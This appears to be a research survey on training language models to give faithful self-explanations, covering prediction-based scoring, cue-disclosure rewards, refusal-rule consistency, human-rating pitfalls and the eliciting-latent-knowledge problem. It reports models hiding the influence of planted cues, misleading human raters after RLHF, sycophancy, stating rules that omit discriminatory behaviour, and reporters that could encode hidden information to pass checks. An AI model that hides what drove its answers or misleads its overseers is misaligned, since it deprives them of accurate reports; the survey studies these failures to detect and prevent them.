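A faithful explanation should help a receiver predict the target's behavior on related inputs. Training depends on the converse, that an explanation which helps with prediction is faithful. The argument is that each new input changes some factors and leaves others alone, so a receiver given the wrong factor will predict changes in behavior that don't happen and miss changes that do. Over enough inputs, only an explanation that names the real cause should keep scoring well.

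This works only if the new inputs separate the cause from whatever usually accompanies it. Suppose the test messages that contain both "bleach" and "ammonia" are exactly the ones that ask about storing cleaning products. The explanation "the model refuses questions about storing cleaning products" then predicts refusals just as accurately as the keyword rule. The crossword clue would distinguish the two explanations, but only if the test included it.

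Mayne and colleagues chose real records because artificial edits often produce incoherent inputs, such as medically impossible patients. But real records preserve the correlations in the data, so a feature that merely accompanies the cause can serve as a proxy for it.

Another of their experiments shows that the score can depend only weakly on the target's own process. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same original answer. For the Qwen 3 family, NSG fell only from 34.2% to 31.2%. Across five families, the replacement explanations kept between 88% and 95% of the gain, although the models that wrote them had no access to the target's computation.

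Mayne and colleagues emphasize the remaining advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they attribute to self-knowledge. The advantage was consistent and also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't write out private reasoning before they answer. But a training objective would reward the outsider's explanation nearly as much as the model's own. Models that learn from similar text probably use similar criteria, so the outsider may often guess the right cause, and the score can't distinguish such a guess from a report based on self-knowledge.

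*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found the same pattern in reading comprehension. Llama-3-8B's written reasoning improved a receiver's predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage or the task that helped predict any of the models.

Prediction tests expose some false explanations. In one of Mayne and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men, although its explanation had led all five receivers to predict that it would continue straight. Across the models, 5% to 15%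 of explanations misled every receiver.

### Planted hints and ordinary questions

Accurate predictions best support a claim about cause when the experimenter controls the cause. In Counterfactual Simulation Training, Hase and Potts insert a cue into a multiple-choice question, such as the user's opinion or a leaked answer key, and then remove it to create the new input. If the target's answer changes when the cue is removed, the cue influenced the original answer, and reasoning that discloses this influence helps the receiver predict the change. If the answer stays the same, reasoning that attributes it to the cue misleads the receiver.

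The training loss for a question $x$ compares reasoning $r^+$ that led to a correct prediction with reasoning $r^-$ that led to a wrong one:

$$-R\,\log p(r^+,y^+\mid x)\;-\;\lambda R\,\log\big(1-p(r^-,y^-\mid x)\big)$$

Here $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the answers that follow, $\lambda$ is 0.4, and $R$ weights the example by how much the reasoning helped or misled the receiver. The loss penalizes the model for giving a misleading account of whether it relied on a cue, not for relying on one.

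Most answers don't depend on the cue, so a receiver could be right most of the time by never predicting a change. Hase and Potts therefore use the geometric mean of the receiver's accuracy on cue-driven answers and its accuracy on the others, which is zero if it never predicts a change. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On the sentence pairs, the receiver identified 87% of cue-driven answers after training, up from 12%, and wrongly attributed fewer than 3% of the others to the cue. A second receiver that didn't see the reasoning improved very little, so the gain came from the reasoning.

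One test question described a woman who ate the last donut after her husband said he was saving it. The user added that they didn't think this was morally unacceptable. Before training, the model agreed and justified its answer without acknowledging the user's influence. After training, it argued that the act was inconsiderate, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and then gave the same answer. A reader can tell from this explanation that the model would have answered differently without the user's opinion.

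The method works partly because the model rewrites its failed reasoning. In this case, it was instructed to state openly that the cue influenced the answer. With rewriting, the score reached 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning without rewriting took more than ten hours to reach the same score. Rewriting also generalized better to unfamiliar cues, scoring 81% compared with about 67% without it. Just asking the model for faithful reasoning was much less effective, even when the prompt described the test in detail.

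But training did not teach a general habit of disclosing influences. The training cues in the main experiments all favored an answer. When Hase and Potts also trained a model on cues that argue against an answer, such as a code comment marking one option as incorrect, its score on these cues rose only from 53% to 57%, while its score on cues that favor an answer rose from 34% to 72%. They relate this result to language models' known difficulties with negation.

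The gains almost disappeared on ordinary questions without a planted cue, where training improved the receiver's accuracy by only about 2 points. A language model wrote related questions for these, for example by replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance. Hase and Potts kept only questions on which the target and the receiver disagreed about the correct answer, so the receiver couldn't succeed by working out its own answer.

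Even this small gain didn't always come from better reasoning. On two of the four datasets, the reasoning's contribution grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0 points. On the other two, the receiver without the reasoning improved as well, which means the target's answers had become easier to predict. A broad exam of factual knowledge showed no gain. Training on planted cues didn't help with ordinary questions, nor did training on ordinary questions help with planted cues.

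The gap probably arises because an explanation involving a planted cue only has to disclose whether the cue changed the answer, while an explanation for an ordinary question has to give a criterion that also covers questions the explainer hasn't seen. The rewriting results support this. Nearly all rewrites succeeded for planted cues, but for ordinary questions the success rate peaked at 70% to 80%, even with ten attempts per question.

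### Rewarding the mention of a cause

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reward disclosure directly, without a receiver that predicts anything. They insert a word or phrase into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. Let $I$ be 1 if it does, and let $M$ be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion. The reward is

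$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M=I\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For example, one question asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Suppose the model answers "to be helpful", but changes its answer to "to take credit" when the question says Jordan "secretly" stayed late. The explanation of the new answer earns the reward only if it mentions "secretly". Other insertions are hints, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". In the training data, half of the insertions change the answer, so always mentioning or never mentioning them earns only half of the possible reward.

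Cheah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO and measured the correlation between an insertion's influence and its mention in the explanation. For hints, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. For single inserted words, it rose from near zero to 0.536 and 0.404, respectively. If the explanations mention the insertion half the time, a correlation of 0.664 means that mention and influence agree on about 83% of examples. The highest correlation on datasets the models hadn't trained on was 0.691.

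They also trained models with supervised learning to answer yes or no when asked directly whether an insertion had changed their answer. These models learned to detect the influence, but their ordinary explanations still did not disclose it. The supervised explainers of Li, Guo and colleagues also answer direct questions about a named cue, so their accuracy may not carry over to explanations given without such a question.

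Rewarding an explanation for mentioning the inserted word is weaker than rewarding it for making a correct causal claim. The detector looks for forms of the word, so it would count "Jordan secretly stayed late, but this is irrelevant" as a mention and miss a paraphrase such as "without telling anyone". The trained models wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no insertion, and shorter explanations are less likely to name a factor that had no influence.

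The influence labels also come from the model before training. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement could come from the model's decisions shifting toward these old labels, but they didn't measure the shift. Training on one kind of insertion transferred poorly to the other. After training on single words, Llama showed a small effect on hints, with a correlation of 0.178, but Qwen showed no such effect. Training on hints didn't transfer to single words.

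### Coins and refusal rules

An explanation can also describe how a model behaves across a class of inputs. Self-CTRL (Pres et al.) prompts the model for such a description and, in a separate context, samples its behavior on one input from the class. The reward measures how well the description and the behavior agree.

Their coin task makes this exact. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For 50 coins, it saw both sequences of flips and the stated probability, and for the other 50 it saw only flips. Pres and colleagues then used 40 of these 50 coins for Self-CTRL and held out ten. The model states a probability $p$ for a coin and separately writes a sequence with $h$ heads and $t$ tails. The reward for the stated probability is

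$$\frac{h\log p+t\log(1-p)}{h+t}.$$

If the model's own flips come up 70 heads and 30 tails, stating a 0.7 probability of heads earns an average reward of −0.61 per flip, while stating 0.5 earns −0.69 and stating 0.9 earns −0.76. The reward is highest when the stated probability equals the share of heads, and a vague answer isn't possible.

On the held-out coins, the $R^2$ between the stated probabilities and the model's flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. (An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than always stating the average.) A model trained on the correct probabilities for the other 90 coins reached 0.62. Training for agreement with its own behavior thus taught the model about as much as training on the correct probabilities, although ten coins are too few for a precise comparison.

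Refusal rules are harder to score. Pres and colleagues asked Llama to describe how it handles a category of requests, such as those involving personal data. Eight jurors, all the same language model but prompted with different moral outlooks, then judged whether Llama's response to a real request followed the stated rule. The researchers first wanted the jurors to estimate how likely each response was under the rule, but the estimates varied too little to be useful for training. They consider this change to the reward their method's biggest limitation.

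The change matters because a rule can be compatible with a response without predicting it. In early runs, the model often converged on the rule "be safe" for every category. Almost any response can count as safe under some reading, so the rule was nearly impossible to break. It would also barely help a receiver predict responses, so its NSG should be close to zero. Pres and colleagues reduced the problem by asking for specific criteria, using separate categories and choosing jurors with conflicting views.

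A specific rule can also go untested. Before training, Llama stated that it would not promote discrimination, but it agreed to search applicants' personal statements for signs that minority candidates might struggle with a university's "traditional values". After training on explanations, it still complied, but its stated rule for the same category was now that it would not give instructions for suicide, recipes for explosives or the addresses of public figures. All eight jurors accepted the response as consistent with this rule, although their instructions were to reject any rule that was irrelevant to the request. The new rule is compatible with the model's behavior, but it omits the fact an auditor would most want to know, that the model helps with this kind of discrimination.

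Training can also fail when the inputs never reach a rule's boundary. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly all of the training requests, so the jurors had few refusals to compare with its rules. A precise rule and a vague one scored about the same, because both allowed the model to comply. The jurors' scores rose during training, but the rules barely became more useful for predicting refusals. In the bleach example, if no training message contained both words, the keyword rule and "the model answers questions about cleaning products" would earn the same reward.

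A separate model, Gemini, read each rule and wrote new requests that Llama should refuse or answer under that rule. Before training, Llama refused 36% of the requests it should have refused. After training on explanations, it refused 92% and still answered 99% of the requests its rule allowed.

Part of this gain may come from rules shifting to predictions that are easier to get right. If a rule only excludes extreme requests, the test requests will tend to be extreme, and Llama would probably have refused many of them anyway. One of the published test requests is for instructions on how to engineer a highly lethal virus.

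A second evaluation avoids this problem by using 400 borderline requests that Gemini wrote without seeing the rules. NSG on these requests rose from −0.09 to 0.81. Given the reported accuracy without explanations, this implies that Gemini's accuracy with the explanation rose from about 71% to 95%. The new rules were therefore informative about Llama's real behavior. But if Llama answered most of the borderline requests, a single sentence saying so might have produced much of this gain.

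To test whether the comparison with behavior mattered, Pres and colleagues trained a baseline with the same prompts and the same reinforcement learning procedure. The baseline's judge saw the request and the stated rule, but not the model's response, and had to decide whether the rule was specific to the topic and accurately described how the model would respond. On validation requests, the jurors gave this baseline a consistency score of 0.42, compared with 0.84 for explanation training. Some advantage was inevitable because explanation training optimized the jurors' score directly, but the gap suggests that a judge's prediction of the response can't replace evidence about the model's behavior.

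### Changing the behavior instead

When an explanation and a behavior disagree, training can remove the disagreement by changing either one. In the bleach example, training could change the explanation by replacing the safety reason with the keyword rule. Or it could keep the safety reason and teach the model to answer the crossword clue and refuse the storage question even when it contains brand names. The safety reason would then predict the model's behavior, although it was wrong when the model first gave it.

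Self-CTRL controls this choice with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal L=\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{behavior}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\text{explanation}}$$

The behavior loss changes only the responses, and the explanation loss changes only the rules. When $\lambda$ is 0 or 1, a further penalty limits drift in the other. Whenever behavior can change, training also includes a reward for engaging with requests, because a model that claims to refuse everything and does so would otherwise be perfectly consistent. The results for Llama were:

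| What training changes | NSG on borderline requests | Refusals that match the rule | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.09 | 36% | 15.0% |
| Explanations ($\lambda=0$) | 0.81 | 92% | somewhat below 15% |
| Both ($\lambda=0.5$) | 0.66 | 91% | 3.5% |
| Behavior ($\lambda=1$) | −0.29 | 62% | 0.5% |

The last column gives the share of harmful requests that the model complied with in HarmBench, a standard safety test. Changing the behavior made the model much safer, but it also raised the refusal rate for harmless messages from 1% to 10%.

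The low NSG after behavior training has two causes. Llama's original rules were vague, so training the model to follow them mostly made it more cautious in general. Gemini could predict that caution without reading the rules, and its accuracy without an explanation rose from 73.0% to 78.5%. This higher baseline reduces the possible uplift but can't by itself make it negative. Gemini's accuracy with the rules, inferred from the figures, was about 72%, so the rules still misled it. Pres and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to follow its rules on the training requests but not on new ones.

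A second baseline rewarded responses that a judge considered right for the model, without showing the judge any stated rule. The baseline model's refusals matched its own stated rules slightly more often than did the refusals of the model trained to follow its rules. The stated rules therefore added little to behavior training in this setup.

Both kinds of change can raise an explanation's score, so developers can't tell from the score alone which one occurred. They can check by comparing the model's behavior before and after training, or by testing whether a receiver without the explanation has also improved, as Hase and Potts did.

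### How the choice of test affects the score

Uplift depends heavily on the questions and on the receiver. Mayne and colleagues found that average NSG ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes diagnoses. They also warn that an explanation may lack information needed to predict the model's answer to a new input. For instance, a model's explanation for answering that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea might be that it compared their weights. To predict whether the same model would answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, a receiver would need the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

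*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) held the explanations fixed and varied how each question was altered. The researchers replaced a key term with a related one, changed "all" to "some", reversed an assumption, added background facts, or had a language model write a related question. When the receiver was a weaker language model, replacing a key term often produced the largest uplift, while changing words such as "all" was among the best options for a stronger one. The average uplift was about 30 points for the weaker receiver and 15 for the stronger one, which already predicted the answers better without help. A developer could therefore roughly double the measured uplift from the same explanations by choosing the weaker receiver.

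The form of the explanation matters as well. Hong and Roth's reading comprehension study used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single passage. For Llama-3-8B, the uplift in exactly correct predictions was:

| Explanation | Uplift |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 points |
| The most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 16.9 points |
| A justification written after the answer | 3.2 points |
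| The same kind of evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 points |
| The most influential word, quoted in a fixed template | −0.3 points |

Fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit of quoting evidence, so better prose didn't make the model easier to predict. The large advantage of step-by-step reasoning over justifications written afterward may be specific to this task, because the two performed about equally well in the study that varied the questions.

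That study also tested 28 people. Explanations raised their accuracy in predicting GPT-4's answers from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to illustrate how a persuasive detail unrelated to the model's next answer can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

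## Training on what people find plausible

In Hong and Roth's study, people who read explanations of GPT-4's answers became much more confident but barely better at predicting the model. An explainer can also train directly on people's judgments, which makes convincing them the objective. People can write explanations for it to imitate, mark the parts of an input that should matter, or rate finished explanations.

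### Imitating explanations people wrote

*e-SNLI* (Camburu et al., 2018) adds human-written explanations to an existing set of 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair is labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Workers saw the sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered and explained the label. One worker explained the contradiction between an adult holding a stick and an adult walking away empty-handed by writing that holding a stick means using one's hands. This explanation is about the sentences, and no model had made a decision for the worker to explain.

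Camburu and colleagues then trained a network to classify the pairs and write explanations, with the loss

$$\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{label}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{explanation}}.$$

The part that writes the explanation receives the correct label during training, even when the classifier would have chosen another, so it learns how a person would justify a given label. After training, it receives the classifier's choice and justifies that label in the same way.

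Classification accuracy stayed at 84%, but when the label was right, only about 35% of the explanations were correct. An explanation counts as correct if it justifies the label, regardless of what led the network to that label. A second design writes the explanation first and predicts the label from it alone. This raised the share of correct explanations to 64% and lowered label accuracy to about 82%.

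Camburu and colleagues conclude that accidental patterns are a much poorer basis for correct explanations than for correct labels. A model that saw only the second sentence of each pair got 66 of 100 labels right, because words such as "nobody" often signal a contradiction. A model that wrote explanations from the same sentence got fewer than 7 of 100 right. This result seems to favor imitation, but the loss doesn't penalize a model whose classifier relies on "nobody" while its explanation writer uses both sentences to produce a correct justification.

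### Matching the parts people marked

Explanation-guided learning, a method used mostly with images, compares a map of the pixels that influenced the model with the region people consider relevant. Its loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{exp}}(\xi(f,x,y),\tilde e),$$

where $\xi$ produces the map for model $f$ and $\tilde e$ is the marked region.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether better maps come with better decisions. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a colored square in one corner that indicated the right class in up to 95% of the training images. They used the outline of the clothing as the marked region. Training the maps to match it raised the share of influence inside the outline by up to 14 points on average, but accuracy on images with randomly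 assigned shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points.

The same outlines worked better when used to change the training images. When the model also trained on copies that showed only the clothing, accuracy rose by up to 4.8 points on average. The gain was clearest for shortcuts that masking could remove, such as the colored square, and weaker for a color cast over the whole image.

An algorithm computes the influence maps in this training from the model, but the maps measure only how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. They can therefore miss a feature that the output depends on, so they may not tie the score to the model's workings. Suppose the output is $\sigma(20(s-0.5))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and $s$ is 1 when the colored square is present and 0 when it is absent. At $s=1$ the slope is about 0.0009, so the map shows almost no influence,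 even though removing the square moves the output from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

In one of the colored-square settings, training with a combination of objectives improved accuracy, reduced the model's reliance on the square and made the maps focus more on the clothing. But the maps became worse at identifying the pixels whose replacement changed the model's output. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had changed the explanations more than the model's behavior.

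### One score for two different models

A rating depends on the request $x$, the answer $y$ and the explanation $z$, so we can write it as $g(x,y,z)$. If two models $f_1$ and $f_2$ both answer $y$ to $x$, the same explanation gets the same rating for both, even if they reached the answer in different ways. The same holds for the similarity between $z$ and an explanation that a person wrote.

Suppose two models refuse a question about storing bleach, one because it follows the keyword rule and the other because it recognizes the danger of poisonous gas. An explanation that cites the danger is true only of the second model. Raters who see only the request, the refusal and the explanation cannot tell the models apart, so training pushes the explainers for both models toward the same text. Training produces a true explanation only if the model happens to work as people expect.

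Jacovi and Goldberg hold that training a text generator on human explanations does not guarantee that its explanations will be faithful. They also advise against using correct labels to evaluate faithfulness, because an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and correct labels bring in people's views of what the model ought to do. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. They suggest that the worst case here may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

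They argue that only someone who already understands a model can judge faithfulness, so they also rule out human training labels. This is too strong, because someone who has seen how the model answers the several hundred variations of the bleach question could reject the safety reason. But that person would be relying on the model's behavior, which is the same evidence that behavior prediction uses.

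### What the model knows and what a person would believe

An explainer can go wrong even if people judge every training example correctly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions, and the AI chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some actions would make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. A reporter, an explainer with access to the predictor's internal computation, learns to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

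The argument has five steps:

1. The predictor forecasts the fake footage accurately, so its internal state must somehow represent the tampering.
2. People can label only the situations they understand. The training data may include tampering, but only tampering that people can recognize.
3. A reporter can fit these labels by translating the predictor's representation of the diamond into human terms. Christiano and colleagues call this the direct translator.
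4. A reporter can also fit them by working out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the footage. This is the human simulator.
5. The two give identical answers wherever people judge correctly, so they have the same loss. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

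Labeling errors favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training questions, a perfect simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a translator that is always right matches 990. A human simulator explaining the bleach refusal would give the safety reason, even if the target model's activations clearly showed a match on two keywords.

Christiano and colleagues consider it unclear whether training would produce the simulator or a different reporter. They want a method that works in the worst case, so one plausible situation in which a proposal fails is enough to rule it out. In the simplified situations they use, the predictor and the person both make inferences using networks of linked probabilities.

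| Proposal | Why it might favor the translator | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the person who did the tampering to label the footage | That person knows what viewers would miss | A better simulator could consider everything a person might think of, and still miss what nobody understands |
| Use AI to teach people more before they label | People can then judge harder cases | Teaching them all that the predictor learned may take far more computation than training the predictor |
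| Have people adopt whichever model of the world predicts best | Their knowledge would match the predictor's | That model may contain nothing recognizable as a diamond |
| Penalize complexity | A simulator has to contain a whole model of human belief | Translating from a very large predictor may be more complex still |
| Penalize computation | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating a person may take less work than searching a very large predictor |
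| Penalize use of the predictor's final results | A translator doesn't need the predicted footage | A viewer's belief may be predictable before the truth is |
| Penalize inconsistent answers across situations | A simulator changes its answer when tampering becomes visible | A simulator could choose answers that pass the checks |
| Reward answers that help another AI guess the predictor's activations | True answers contain information about them | The answers can contain a code |

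In the objection about final results, a robber rigs the camera to show a safe diamond, then decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, viewers are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber may still steal it. A reporter that answers as soon as it can predict this belief uses less of the predictor's computation, so the penalty favors it.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 entries to a contest on this problem, discusses a proposal to reward answers that help another AI guess the activations. This is close to the objective of a natural language autoencoder. The review's objection is that a reporter could hide information in its phrasing, or encode it in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. Removing variation in phrasing prevents only the first method. Dingeto's toy stories contain an example of the second,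 in which the verbalizer used the false claim "paint" to pass other information to the reconstructor.

None of these objections shows that the problem is unsolvable, and in 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. Denamganaï points out that any experiment that labels an explainer's account of an activation true or false must either solve this problem or assume it doesn't arise. Denamganaï's study therefore tests only claims that can be checked against the conversation.

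### When approval rises faster than correctness

In the best-known experiment on training for approval, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). In one version, the reward came from a model trained on public votes between chatbot responses. Human readers then had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story.

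*The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that approval rose by 9.4 points after training, while correctness fell by 1.8 points. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, readers accepted the wrong answer 70.2% of the time, up from 46.7%. The trained model often invented or cherry-picked evidence. In a programming task where the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, approval rose by 14.3 points with almost no gain in correctness.

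In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the experiment's code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story. Training could therefore reward an argument only for sounding right.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they kept the newer model but again cut the stories short and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as it had in the original setup. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming experiment, where the code had also cut short about a third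 of the prompts.

In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen's team defends withholding the story from the reward model, arguing that real raters lack the time to check long texts. The original paper did not mention this choice, and the critics are right that the results are weak evidence about training in which the reward can depend on the facts. But a judge of explanations of a model's internals normally has no access to the facts, because the request and the answer don't show the computation. The parallel isn't exact, because Wen's model usually lacked the information it needed to be right, while an explainer of activations may have it.

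Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared a model's statements with its internal estimates. A shopping assistant based on Llama-3-8B had to tell users whether the cheapest product had a feature they wanted. The table shows how often it claimed that the product did:

| What the assistant knew | Before training for user satisfaction | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
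| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To test whether the model had become confused, Liang and colleagues posed the same question as multiple choice and measured the probability of each option. They conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, and that its ability to recognize the truth had declined less. Its answers to shoppers thus moved away from information it still had, much as a human simulator's answers can differ from what the predictor represents.

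One remedy is to delay the rating. *RLHS* (2025) gives evaluators a simulation of what happens after a user follows a model's advice. In three advisory tasks and in experiments with people, this led to better outcomes for users than immediate feedback did, and satisfaction stayed high. Raters of explanations could similarly see the target model's behavior on further inputs, so they would not be judging plausibility alone.

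Training for approval has also caused problems in a widely used product. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how GPT-4o, after an update in April 2025, encouraged a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive to mislead is real and has affected deployed systems, but they attribute those cases to feedback from users rather than ratings from paid annotators. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes when preference data tilt the reward and the model's behavior toward agreement. An explainer trained for approval could learn to confirm what its user already suspects about the model.

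None of these experiments trained an activation explainer on human ratings, so the effect of such ratings on these explainers can only be inferred from other tasks.

### Whether people prefer unfaithful explanations

A direct test would show people a faithful and an unfaithful explanation of the same decision and ask which they prefer. The closest evidence comes from *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), which trains models to give explanations more consistent with the input words that influenced their decisions. Three graduate students rated 80 explanations from before and after this training, with averages of 2.92 and 2.88 out of 3. They showed no clear preference for the less consistent explanations, but with scores so close to the maximum, the study could hardly have detected one. Training on these ratings would have done almost nothing to favor the more consistent explanations.

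Other studies show that explanations influence people whether or not the answer is right. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible 200 answers to commonsense questions were. Arguments written by language models raised or lowered the ratings, depending on whether they were for or against the answer, even though people need little help with such questions. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* that explanations can make wrong answers look correct to people and to language models used as evaluators.

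Explanations can also increase satisfaction without improving understanding, or the reverse. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes a study in which explanations of what would have changed a decision increased satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's predictions compared with simpler explanations. In another study, such explanations improved predictions without reliably increasing confidence. People's approval is a poor guide to which explanation is informative, though they don't consistently prefer the less informative one.

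### The case for plausibility

A faithful explanation is useless to someone who can't follow it. A complete list of a network's multiplications would describe exactly how the bleach model reached its refusal, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to trust the model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explanation should be both faithful and usable, because people can't safely act on an unfaithful one. It suggests using language models to translate technical explanations into ordinary language, and checking that the translation hasn't added or dropped causal claims.

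They also want ratings to account for who is judging. A layperson may accept a diagnosis explained in medical terms when a doctor would notice its faulty reasoning. On subjective questions, such as whether a post is hate speech, people can give different valid reasons, so scoring against a single reference explanation would penalize good alternatives. Better raters and more references would make the training signal more accurate about the task but wouldn't connect it to the target model's computation.

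Human concepts are also a reasonable starting point for explaining models that learned from human writing. An explanation that seems plausible to an outside observer is often approximately right, as the borrowed explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study suggest.

Plausibility can therefore serve as a prior, a starting probability that evidence then revises. Suppose an auditor initially considers the safety reason 99 times as likely as the keyword rule. The model then refuses a harmless message that contains both words. If such a refusal has a probability of 0.98 under the keyword rule and 0.02 under the safety reason, it shifts the odds by a factor of 49 toward the keyword rule. A second, independent refusal shifts them by another factor of 49, and the keyword rule is now favored by

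$$\frac{49^2}{99}\approx 24\text{ to }1.$$

Training on ratings alone uses the initial odds without applying the two factors of 49. It works best when a model behaves as people expect and worst when the model follows a strange rule, which is when an auditor most needs an explanation.

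## Reinforcement learning against a judge of explanation quality

A language model can rate explanations in place of people. It is fast enough to score every explanation in a training run, and developers can give it evidence that human raters rarely have. But the judge can only penalize errors it can detect from its input, so the developers' choice of input limits what training can reward, however carefully they write the judge's instructions.

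### One refusal and three judges

Suppose an explainer writes three explanations of the bleach refusal. Two are the safety reason and the keyword rule. The other is well written but has nothing to do with the request: "The model refused because the user asked for the dose of a prescription drug." One judge sees only the explanation, and another also sees the request and the refusal. A third judge sees all of this and how the model handled two other messages: it refused the crossword clue, and it answered the storage question when brand names replaced the chemicals. The judges might give these scores out of 10:

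| Explanation | Explanation only | Plus request and refusal | Plus the two other messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription drug | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety reason | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Keyword rule | 4 | 4 | 9 |

If GRPO compares the three explanations as a group, the safety reason gets an advantage of +0.46 when the judge reads only the explanation, +1.31 when it also reads the request and refusal, and −0.56 when it reads the other messages too. Training therefore makes the safety reason more likely in the first two cases and less likely in the third.

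A judge that sees only the explanation can reward clarity, detail and consistency, but these qualities don't tie the text to the refusal it is supposed to explain. In Hong and Roth's study, fluently rewritten evidence barely helped a receiver predict the target model, yet such a judge would probably have rated it highly.

If the judge also sees the request and the refusal, it can reject the explanation about a prescription drug. Like a human rater, though, it still can't tell whether danger or a pair of keywords caused the refusal. A more capable judge might favor the safety explanation even more strongly, because it has learned why models usually refuse.

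Scoring with a rubric, a fixed list of criteria, has the same limit. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) has OpenAI's o3 model use a rubric to score "faithfulness", which is whether a model's written reasoning agrees with its final answer, as 0, ½ or 1. Reasoning that arrives at 12 followed by the answer 15 would lose marks, but the safety reason followed by a refusal would get full marks. The paper uses this score only as a measurement. As a training reward, it would favor explanations that fit the answer, regardless of what produced the answer.

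### Reward models that favor silence

Ferreira and colleagues built two tasks to measure what happens when a reward model has access to the prompt and the response but not to what caused the response. Each prompt contains a useful cue and an instruction not to use it. In Math Book, the model solves algebra problems, and the prompt includes a few worked solutions, one of which is for the problem itself. In BiasQA, the model chooses a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence that mentions someone's profession, and the prompt tells it not to rely on stereotypes.

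To test whether the model used the cue, they replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 75.2% of the algebra problems right with the solution in the prompt and 56.4% without it. Only 2.7% of its responses acknowledged using the solution.

The reward model gives the target an incentive not to admit using the solution. For 200 problems, a larger Llama model wrote correct responses that admitted using the solution and correct responses that didn't. When the prompt prohibited using the solution, the reward model gave lower scores to the responses with admissions. Without the prohibition, both kinds scored well. These scores were reasonable given the reward model's input, because an admission is visible evidence of a broken rule, while a response without one appears to follow the rule.

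Choosing the best of 16 responses by the reward model's score raised accuracy on Math Book to 93.6%, while acknowledgments fell to 1.7%. Much of this gain was legitimate, since accuracy without the solution also rose, to 78.6%. The gap between accuracy with and without the solution narrowed from 18.8 to 15.0 points.

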